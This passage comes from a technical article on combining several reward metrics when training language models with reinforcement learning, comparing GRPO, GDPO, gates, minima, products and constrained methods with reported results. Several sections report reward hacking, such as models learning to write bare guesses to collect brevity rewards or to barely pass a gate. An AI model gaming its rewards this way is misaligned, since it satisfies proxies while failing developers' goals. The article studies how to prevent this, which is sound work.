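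Here $r_{k,i}$ is answer $i$'s score on reward $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When the totals are 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 and +0.71, so the advantages before the batch step are −1.41 and +1.41. When the totals are 0 and 1, one reward is the same for both answers and contributes nothing, so the advantages before the batch step are −0.71 and +0.71. The batch step keeps the updates from growing as developers add metrics, and without it some of the group's runs failed to converge.

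In another example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although the paper suggests otherwise. The normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel exactly. A tie seems right, since a developer who weights the two rewards equally has declared these answers equally good.

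In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO's advantage depends on an answer's rewards only through their total, whether the scores are continuous or yes-or-no. That is true of anything computed from a weighted sum, and it is a fault only if the weights are wrong. GDPO in effect chooses different weights for each prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) likewise describes GDPO as an implicit weighting that still lets conflicting rewards interfere with each other.

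### The original comparisons

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In tool calling, where a model writes commands for other software, the reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for format was 0 or 1. In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). In coding, they rewarded the share of tests passed, code that ran without errors, and staying within a length limit, which counted only if the program was fully correct. The results selected here are percentages.

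| Task and model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
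| | Too long | 83.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| | Errors when run | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. In coding with only the test and length rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four benchmarks. With all three rewards, that share was about the same, but GDPO produced fewer errors and overlong answers.

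Dropping the division by the standard deviation is a simpler fix, but it failed in the tool-calling experiment, where the model reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. Without the division, the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) do give different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. This variant ranks the answers to each prompt exactly as GRPO does, so the failure came from the size of the advantages.

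### When a metric barely varies

GDPO's division creates a different problem, because it can give a very large weight to a metric that is nearly constant on a prompt. Olaleye and colleagues show that, if the standard deviations are treated as fixed, GDPO follows a weighted sum in which metric $k$ has weight $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$ on prompt $x$, so the weight grows as $\sigma_k(x)$ shrinks. In this invented example, correctness and a style score have equal weights $w_k$, and the style scores differ only by noise.

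| Answer | Correct | Style | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.700 | +0.50 | −0.66 |
| B | 1 | 0.701 | +0.50 | +0.11 |
| C | 1 | 0.702 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| D | 0 | 0.703 | −1.50 | −0.34 |

GDPO pushes correct answer A down harder than wrong answer D because of a 0.003 difference in style. The batch step doesn't correct this, since it multiplies all four advantages by the same number.

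*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) also adds $\epsilon$ to each reward's standard deviation, to stabilise nearly constant rewards. This works only if the standard deviation is smaller than $\epsilon$ or close to it. Olaleye and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0001, which would shrink the style score's contribution in the example by about 7%. Yes-or-no metrics are much safer, because with four answers their standard deviation is either zero, in which case they contribute nothing, or at least 0.50. The risk is greatest for length scores and judges with fine scales.

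GRPO can amplify small differences too. If every answer to a prompt fails the main metric, only the secondary metrics vary. If one of them accounts for nearly all the variation, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, however small that weight is. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in agents trained with an extra reward for each step. The amplified advantages stayed about the same size across a tenfold range of settings, and training collapsed every time.

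### Later results

Several later papers support GDPO. Chen and colleagues found it about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average at answering questions about images, and Ye and colleagues found it better for training image captioners on three rewards. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), an image generator trained with GDPO improved by 10.5% on faithfulness to the prompt and 3.5% on a predictor of human preference, whereas training on either reward alone made the other score worse.

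Other comparisons show little benefit from using GDPO instead of GRPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. At three sizes, average scores on four benchmarks under the two methods were within 0.2 percentage points. At the largest size, GDPO was 1.6 points ahead.

*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result for GDPO, from training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. Average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after training on the summed rewards and 13.4% after GDPO, though almost all of GDPO's answers met the length limit. The batch step, or its interaction with other settings, is a more likely cause than the separate normalisation, because a version that also normalised each reward separately but left out the batch step reached 38.8%. In tool calling, GDPO was about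 1.7 points more accurate than summing at both model sizes.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed runs with GDPO-style methods and attributes the failures mainly to a diluted correctness signal. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the failures are weak evidence about the normalisation itself.

Jiang and colleagues' own amendment multiplies each normalised reward by its weight and its spread in the group, then divides by the sum of those products. The spread cancels the standard deviation that GDPO divides by:

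$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k A_{k,i}}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k))}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}.$$

The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so the answers to each prompt keep their GRPO order. Hu and colleagues' method also keeps that numerator and changes only the denominator. Both groups report better results than with GRPO or GDPO. Jiang and colleagues reached 42.2% on the mathematics benchmarks, and Hu and colleagues' largest coding model averaged 51.5%, against 48.9% for GDPO. Some of the benefit that GDPO's designers attribute to separating the rewards may therefore come from changing how much each prompt counts.

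Other changes reduce the influence of metrics that provide little further training signal. *ODRPO* (2026) splits a score with several levels into yes-or-no thresholds and can weight each by $4\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the share of answers that reach it. The weight is 1 when half the answers reach the threshold and zero when all or none do. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers a metric's weight during training as its average nears the maximum.

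A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum for the standard deviation, equal to the smallest difference in the metric that the developer cares about. With a minimum of 0.05, the style scores in the example would move each advantage by at most 0.03. The developer should then log each metric's effective weight on real groups of answers, since it can't be determined from the written weights or the choice of method.

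None of these methods can show whether the metrics were worth optimising. Hu and colleagues say that normalisation does not correct biased or misspecified rewards. In Olaleye and colleagues' runs with four rewards, GDPO's training reward was about 13% higher than GRPO's, but its accuracy on new prompts was no better (about 0.516 against 0.519). Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to give correct, short answers. GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals, with 42.6% accuracy against 33.2% and an average of 487 tokens against 834. But both methods left the model less accurate than before training, when it answered 47.8% correctly using 2,212 tokens.

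## Choosing the combination rule

Once the metrics share a scale, the developer must choose a formula to combine them into one number. This choice can change which response training favours, even when the scores stay the same. The table gives invented scores for three responses to one prompt and the results of applying four rules to them.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Safety | Mean | Minimum | Product | Safety gate, then accuracy |
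|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.30 | 0.243 | 0 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.261 | 0.95 |

The mean ranks A first. A developer who uses it accepts A's loss of 0.35 on safety relative to B in exchange for gains of 0.25 on accuracy and 0.25 on clarity. The minimum ranks B first because B's worst score is the highest, and a developer who uses it accepts that no gain in accuracy makes up for a low score elsewhere. The product also ranks B first. A's accuracy and clarity are each 1.38 times B's, but its safety is only 0.46 times B's, so A's product is 1.38 × 1.38 × 0.46 ≈ 0.88 times B's. The last rule gives zero to any response with a safety score below 0.5 and ranks the rest by accuracy, so it ranks C first. Under that rule, a safety score of 0.55 is as good as 0.65, and clarity doesn't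 matter.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum of the metric scores $r_k$ is

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

and the mean is the case with equal weights. The rule assumes a fixed exchange rate. One point of metric $j$ is always worth $w_j/w_k$ points of metric $k$, whether the response scores 0.9 on metric $j$ or 0.1. A surplus on an easy metric can therefore pay for a deficit on a hard one.

A higher weight on safety makes a low safety score count for more, but high scores on the other metrics can still make up for it. If accuracy and clarity keep a weight of 1, C wins once the safety weight passes 1.4, and B wins once it passes 1.5. But at a weight of 1.5, a response with scores of (1, 1, 0.2) would beat all three. Some balanced responses can't win under any weights. If two metrics have weights that add up to 1, and three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), the balanced response always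 gets 0.45 and at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more.

*GDEPO* (2026) points out that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage in training because of the other rewards in the sum. Suppose correctness is worth 1 point and two style metrics are worth 0.6 each. In a group of four, one correct answer with no style points gets 1, and three wrong answers with perfect style get 1.2 each. The correct answer is below the group's mean of 1.15, so GRPO makes it less likely.

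In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trace this reward hacking to fixed weights, under which very different sets of scores can have the same total and training favors whichever metrics are easiest to raise. Their method changes the weights during training, giving more weight to metrics that lag, fluctuate or have stopped improving. They report better balance among the metrics and better downstream performance than with fixed weights.

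### Why a larger weight may not help

In a simple model, reweighting stops working when the policy rarely solves the problem. Suppose a bare guess always earns a reward for brevity but is never correct, while a full solution is never short and is correct with probability $\rho$. With weights $w_P$ on correctness and $w_A$ on brevity, the guess earns $w_A$ and the full solution earns $\rho w_P$ on average. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the full solution earns more on average only if $\rho > 1/9$. The larger weight on correctness therefore favors full solutions on moderately hard problems but not on the hardest ones, where the policy has the most to learn.

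GRPO makes this worse by cancelling the weight on brevity when every answer to a prompt is wrong. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a broader result for a model with two yes-or-no rewards. If a rule combines the two rewards symmetrically and gives credit for earning only one, GRPO's average update leads from any starting point to the behaviour that favours the easier reward, even when some responses can earn both.

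Liu and colleagues tested reweighting with DeepSeek-R1-7B on the mathematics task described earlier, which had a limit of 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length in steps to 0.25, so correctness ended up with four times the weight of length. They then repeated the runs with a gate. In general, a gate pays reward $k$ only if reward $l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

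$$\tilde r_k = \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]\; r_k,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. In these runs, the gate paid the length reward only for correct answers. The percentages below are averages over five benchmarks for the runs with GDPO. Before training, the model answered 68.0% correctly and exceeded the limit in 54.2% of its responses.

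| Weight on length | Accuracy, no gate | Too long, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Too long, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.8 | 0.2 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 68.7 | 0.5 | 70.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 0.5 | 70.8 | 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 69.3 | 1.6 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

Without the gate, lowering the weight to 0.5 changed almost nothing, and even at 0.25 the model kept nearly all its answers short. With the gate, accuracy was about two points higher at every weight, and lowering the weight steadily relaxed the length limit. The gains were larger on AIME, the hardest benchmark, where accuracy at equal weights rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. Under GRPO, the gate improved average accuracy only at lower weights. At equal weights, it left average accuracy at 68.3% but raised the share of overlong answers from 0.9% to 10.7%.

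The gated models also wrote more long answers, and longer reasoning may account for some of their accuracy. A fairer test would lower the ungated weight until both models broke the limit equally often, but the lowest weight tried, 0.25, was still far from that point. Moderate reweighting had little effect in this experiment, but whether the gate beats a much smaller weight remains untested.

### Gates

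Li and colleagues compared gates with more rules. They trained two small Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the share of new problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts and its average answer length in tokens.

| Training reward | Solved, 1.7B | Length, 1.7B | Solved, 4B | Length, 4B |
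|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 | 9 | 0.222 | 9 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.151 | 9 | 0.217 | 9 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

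The models learned to write little more than a guessed answer under every rule except the gate. The gate lowered accuracy by three to five percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, but it made the answers 33% and 44% shorter.

A second experiment included a reward for negative final answers, which are correct for about 5% of the problems. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger model still solved 61.6% of the problems, but the smaller one solved 4.0% and gave a negative answer almost every time. Weights that work for one model can therefore fail for another. Li and colleagues designed these secondary rewards to be easy to exploit, so the results show how badly the rules can fail, but not how often they do.

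Their gate multiplies the primary reward $R_P$ by a bonus for the secondary ones:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With one secondary reward and $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. The developer must decide which metric is primary. When that isn't obvious, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each metric alone and choosing the one that changes the policy least, since an easy exploit usually changes it a lot. In all their settings that metric was correctness, though a metric that barely changes the policy may still be a poor measure of what the developer wants.

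If every response to a prompt fails a hard gate, they all tie, including those that nearly passed, so the reward gives no guidance. *CONCUR* (2026) uses a softer gate for mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing. When the primary score $p$ is below 0.5, each gated secondary score $s_k$ becomes $\min\{s_k, p\}$; otherwise it stays the same. If safety is the primary metric in the three-response example, A's accuracy and clarity both fall to 0.3, so its mean falls from 0.70 to 0.30. C then has the highest mean, 0.667 to B's 0.650.

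*What Broke & Why* describes a search agent for which a gate repaired a failed linear sum. The repaired reward was

$$R = F_1 + F_1\cdot\sigma(F_1)\cdot(\text{grounding} + \text{cost} + \text{redundancy} + \text{action penalty}),$$

where $F_1$ measures how well the answer matches the right one on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The sigmoid only varies between 0.50 and 0.73 here, so the plain factor $F_1$ does most of the gating. Penalties behind a gate need a limit. If the four terms added up to −1.5, a perfect answer would earn 1 − 0.73 × 1.5 ≈ −0.10, less than the zero for a completely wrong one.

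A policy can exploit a gate by producing responses that barely pass, or by gaming the primary metric to unlock all the other rewards. A low threshold has a similar effect. In Olaleye and colleagues' runs with four rewards, any answer with a positive accuracy score opened the gate. Whitening raised the training reward 3.9% above GDPO's, with the three gated rewards accounting for about two thirds of the gain, but accuracy on new prompts was about 0.03 lower.

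### The minimum and the disagreement penalty

The minimum, $R = \min_k r_k$, assumes that a given number means the same level of quality on every metric. Only the lowest score counts, so (0.95, 0.95, 0.65) earns no more than (0.65, 0.65, 0.65), and a policy whose lowest score is safety gets no reward for becoming more accurate. The rule is also sensitive to noise, because the harshest metric or a measurement that comes out low by chance decides the result.

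For yes-or-no rewards, the minimum gives a reward only when all of them are met. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, only 0.6% of the smaller model's answers were both correct and short before training. Under the minimum, the model raised that share to 12.5% with bare guesses and stayed there, because a correct long solution received no reward. Training with the gate, which rewarded correct long solutions, raised the share to 16.4%. For the larger model, the shares were 20.5% with the minimum and 33.2% with the gate. The gate therefore produced a higher average minimum than training on the minimum did.

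Another cautious rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean $\bar r$:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_K).$$

It suits several judges of the same quality, where disagreement suggests that at least one is wrong. In the three-response example, any $\lambda$ above about 0.18 makes B the winner. But accuracy and safety are different properties, and a gap between them is not a sign of error. With $\lambda = 1$, raising B's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.95 would lower its reward from 0.65 to 0.61. Even among repeated measures, a policy can exploit the rule by finding outputs that all the judges overrate together, because a shared error produces no disagreement. (Experiments with panels of reward models under both cautious rules belong with the question of how far to optimise.)

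### Products and geometric means

The weighted geometric mean is

$$R = \prod_k r_k^{w_k}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks responses in the same order as the product. The effect of a change in one score depends on the percentage change, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.33 counts as much as one from 0.80 to 0.88. Low scores therefore matter more than in a sum, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still compensate for them. *C-MORAL* (2026), a system for designing molecules, uses the geometric mean as a smooth approximation of the minimum, so that a molecule has to do well on all its target properties.

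The rule needs positive scores and a meaningful zero. If the three responses' scores ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the products would be 4.69 for A, 4.49 for B and 4.53 for C, and A would win.

Normalising within the group can cause the same problem. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a ranking system, rescales each metric so that the worst candidate in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then raises the lowest scores to a small positive floor, so that one bad score doesn't make the product zero. Each of the three example responses is worst on one metric, so each would get the floor once. The remaining factors multiply to 0.83 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.71 for C, so the product would favour A, the unsafe response. Rescaling over a fixed range instead keeps the protection the developer wanted from the product.

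In direct comparisons, multiplying metrics has worked at most modestly better than adding them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplied a quality score by a diversity score. The product did better than a sum on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, and about the same on two others. It also had no mixing weights to tune. In *Self-Harmony* (2025), a product and a sum of the same components reached similar final accuracy in mathematics, though the product improved slightly faster early on.

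### Log-sigmoid rewards relative to a reference answer

Reward models trained on human comparisons have no natural zero. They usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. Only differences between rewards have a meaning. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, supply the missing zero by choosing a reference answer for each prompt, with reward $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ on property $k$, and combine the rewards as

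$$u = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Each sigmoid is the probability that the response beats the reference on one property. Adding the logarithms of the sigmoids gives the log of the probability that the response beats the reference on every property, so the sum acts as a logical "and". This assumes that the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response.

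In one of the paper's examples, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the transformed sum is higher for the balanced response, which has a 0.81 chance of being good on both properties, compared with 0.45 for the other. If we read the scores of A, B and C as such probabilities, their raw totals are 3.55, 1.86 and 3.15. The raw sum is therefore highest for A, while the transformed sum is highest for B, as the product was.

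The transformation also limits the benefit of raising an already high reward. If training uses a penalty of standard strength to keep the policy close to its starting point, raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely under raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as likely under transformed ones. Well below the reference, however, the transformation is nearly linear, so a policy that is bad on two properties can still trade one for the other almost as freely as under a plain sum.

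Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both. For the baseline, they tried nine weightings of the raw rewards and kept the best. Optimizing the transformed sum produced more wins at every distance from the starting model, both in training and when they picked the best of up to 191 samples. In tests with one reward, the transformation also reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

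Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid without the reference made results worse. The choice of reference therefore matters, and it partly replaces weights, because a lower reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, which shifts training toward the others. The evaluator in the main comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward, so the two may have shared some errors.

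### Concave utility functions

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their rule from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person for whom more bread is always better, but each further loaf adds less. The first crumb is enormously valuable to someone who is starving, and one more loaf is worth almost nothing to someone with an endless supply. The paper's transformation of a reward $r$ has a threshold $\tau$, a penalty slope $\beta$ and a curvature $\gamma$:

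$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau,\\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau.\end{cases}$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the upper part becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. The transformed rewards are then added as usual.

In the three-response example, suppose we transform only safety, with $\tau = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The totals are 1.40 for A, 1.44 for B and 1.50 for C, so C wins. But the penalty has a constant slope, whereas the Inada conditions require one that steepens as the score falls, so a large enough surplus on the other metrics can still offset poor safety. For example, a response with scores of (1, 1, 0.3) would total 1.60 and win.

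The researchers trained Gemma 2B with a transformed harmlessness reward and an unchanged helpfulness reward. An AI judge preferred this model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

The steeper penalty mattered more than the diminishing returns. With the penalty alone, the win rates were 65% and 60%. With diminishing returns alone, the model dodged questions, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned their own method but compared it only with an equally weighted sum. Giving harmlessness more weight in that sum might have produced some of the same gain.

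### Constraints with Lagrange multipliers

Sometimes a developer can state a target for a metric more easily than a weight. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi\; v_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \ge \theta_i \text{ for each } i,$$

where $v_0$ is the policy's average score on the main objective, $v_i$ its average on metric $i$, and $\theta_i$ the target. Training then uses $v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i(v_i - \theta_i)$. Each multiplier $\mu_i$ rises while metric $i$ is below its target and falls, but not below zero, while it is above. As *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) makes explicit, the reward at any moment is still a weighted sum, in which training adjusts some of the weights.

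Moskovitz and colleagues used the targets to keep the policy from pushing any metric past the point where it stops being useful. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards, one for word overlap with a reference reply (METEOR) and one for matching the reply's intent. They used an average of other text-quality metrics as a proxy for human judgement. As each reward rose, this average first improved and then fell. The turning points shifted when they considered both rewards together, so they set the targets at the joint turning points and made staying close to the original model the main objective.

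Two constrained versions beat fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs. The best one required each score to equal its target, so a multiplier could turn negative and push an excessive score back down. It also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too low made performance level off early, and targets 10% too high led to over-optimisation. Finding the targets therefore requires some access to the intended property. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum while capping each reward, was unstable and did worse.

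The multipliers are hard to tune. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that the original way of bounding them kept them high for too long after the policy had met its targets, and clipped them instead. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a version of the method collapsed, as did the sums.

A constraint on an average also permits bad individual responses. Suppose a policy must choose among A, B and C to maximise the mean of accuracy and clarity while keeping average safety at 0.5 or more. Always giving C satisfies the constraint and scores 0.725. But the best policy scores 0.76 by giving C 80% of the time and A, which has a safety score of 0.3, the other 20%. Its average safety is exactly 0.5.

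Safe RLHF, a widely used method, has the same weakness because it limits the average of a learned harm score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that either require high confidence that the limit holds or constrain the whole distribution of harm scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. This removes a source of instability, but the expected cost is still an average, so the mixture of A and C would pass.

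### From situation to rule

When a reward covers several properties, each measured more than once, the developer can average the measures of each property first and then combine the averages with a different rule.

| Situation | Rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measures of one property | Mean | Errors that the judges share |
| Repeated measures that may fail on unusual outputs | Mean minus a disagreement penalty, or minimum | Outputs that all judges overrate |
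| Different properties that may trade at a fixed rate | Weighted sum | The easiest metric takes over |
| Different properties that must all be good, which the policy sometimes achieves already | Geometric mean, or log-sigmoid sum for learned rewards | A badly chosen zero or reference |
| Different properties, one with a level that is good enough | Concave utility | A large surplus still pays for a deficit |
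| One main property and easier secondary ones | Gate on the main property | Flaws in the main metric |
| A limit that every response must meet | Gate on that limit | Responses that barely pass |
| A limit on the average over many responses | Constraint with a multiplier | Bad individual responses |

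## Setting the weights from data

Most combination rules have weights, which developers often choose by hand. This requires no human ratings, and anyone can read the weights and object to them. Hand-set weights can also reflect the developer's priorities among properties, which data alone cannot settle.

Equal weights can be hard to beat. In *MetaMetrics*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) fitted combinations of existing metrics to human judgements and compared them with a plain average. One version was a weighted sum, and the other used boosted trees, a model built from many small decision trees. The table shows agreement with human judgements, as correlations for the first three tasks and as the percentage of pairs ranked correctly for the last. The summarisation figures leave out metrics based on large language models.

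| Task | Equal weights | Fitted weighted sum | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Question answering | 0.449 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| Summarisation | 0.151 | 0.174 | 0.210 |
| Choosing the better response | 92.5 | 93.5 | 92.9 |

Fitting the weights made almost no difference in translation but clearly helped in question answering. Equal weights did worse in question answering than the word-overlap metric METEOR alone (0.494), presumably because weak metrics counted as much as strong ones.

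The methods below estimate the weights once and then hold them fixed. (Developers can also search for weights by repeating the training run, or adapt them during a run.)

### Regression on human ratings

The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the starting policy, has people rate them, and scores the same answers with every metric. For GRPO, the developer subtracts each prompt's average from the ratings and the scores, then divides each metric by its within-prompt standard deviation. Least-squares regression finds the weights that minimise

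$$\sum_i \Big(h_i - \sum_k w_k r_{ik}\Big)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the adjusted rating of answer $i$ and $r_{ik}$ its adjusted score on metric $k$. The last step is to check the fitted combination on prompts that the regression did not use.

If people compare pairs of answers instead of rating them, the developer can fit a logistic regression to the score differences:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[r_k(A) - r_k(B)]\Big).$$

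The weights depend on the judge. *JudgeProfile (2026)* describes a similar regression that predicts AI judges' overall verdicts from their verdicts on separate attributes. Weights from two halves of the same judge's data agreed closely (reliability 0.91 to 0.99), but different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. A developer who replaces human ratings with one AI judge's verdicts therefore adopts that judge's priorities.

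One set of weights may not suit every prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 attributes and uses a small neural network to choose their weights from the prompt. Safety can then count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem. They fitted the network to pairs of responses with known preferences. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it started from. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, they are the same for every answer in a GRPO group.

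### How many ratings it takes

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of rated examples from 5 to as many as 640 on three datasets. Agreement with people levelled off at about 80 examples. With fewer, the regression was unstable.

Fitting many metrics to few ratings can be worse than not fitting at all. Ryan and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the metrics from *MetaMetrics* on two tasks with 57 and 37 training examples. The resulting scores correlated negatively with human ratings of new examples (−0.21 and −0.12). For small samples, they recommend dropping the general-purpose metrics and keeping only the ones a language model wrote for the task.

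If the ratings describe whole models rather than single answers, the sample is only as large as the number of models. *Putting HUMANS first (2026)* had seven models and fitted its regression on six, holding out one each time. The reported correlations also include the six models used for fitting, which inflates them.

### Metrics that overlap

Overlapping metrics cause a different problem, collinearity. Suppose two metrics, each with a standard deviation of 1, correlate at 0.95 with each other and have covariances of 0.50 and 0.45 with the ratings. The least-squares weight on the first is

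$$w_1 = \frac{0.50 - 0.95 \times 0.45}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.74,$$

and the same calculation gives −0.26 for the second. If a new sample swapped the two covariances, the weights would swap as well. This hardly matters for predicting ratings, because the metrics nearly always move together. In training, however, the negative weight rewards the policy for lowering a metric that goes with better answers.

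| Method | Weight on first metric | Weight on second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Non-negative least squares | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ridge regression | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Partial least squares | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Non-negative least squares forbids negative weights. *Learning What Evaluators Value (2026)* reports that in practice it does at least as well as the unconstrained version when a higher metric score should never lower the rating. Ridge regression penalises large weights by adding a constant, here 0.5, to each metric's variance in the equations for the weights. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares. With one component, this method makes each weight proportional to the metric's covariance with the ratings. The weights stay stable, but two nearly identical metrics both count almost in full.

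Non-negative or ridge regression is the safer default for training. The developer should also refit on several random subsets of the prompts. If a weight changes sign or size between subsets, the data don't determine it. In that case, merging the overlapping metrics is better than trusting the fit.

### What regression leaves out

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined ten AI judges to predict ratings from 14 simulated people, ranging from a child to a chief executive. The plain average of the judges explained 49.8% of the variance in the ratings, a linear fit 54.4% and a small neural network 57.8%. Some of that gain may come only from matching the raters' scale, which would not change the ranking of answers. The choice of ratings mattered more than the choice of model, since a model of similar flexibility explained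 69.5% of the variance when the target was the average of all 14 ratings instead of one person's.

The harmlessness judge was among the three that contributed least. If few answers in a dataset are harmful, a harmlessness score can explain little, and regression will give it little influence even if harmlessness is important. A developer who wants to limit harm should therefore set that limit separately, for example with a gate, and fit only the remaining weights.

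There is some evidence that fitted combinations can serve as rewards. Ryan and colleagues fitted a combination of three metrics to the recorded successes and failures of an airline service agent and used it to improve the agent's prompts automatically. On 25 new tasks, success rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimiser used the true success signal. The margins of error were 6 and 11 points, so 72% and 68% are not clearly different. Rewriting prompts puts much less optimisation pressure on the metrics than reinforcement learning does.

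### Weights without ratings

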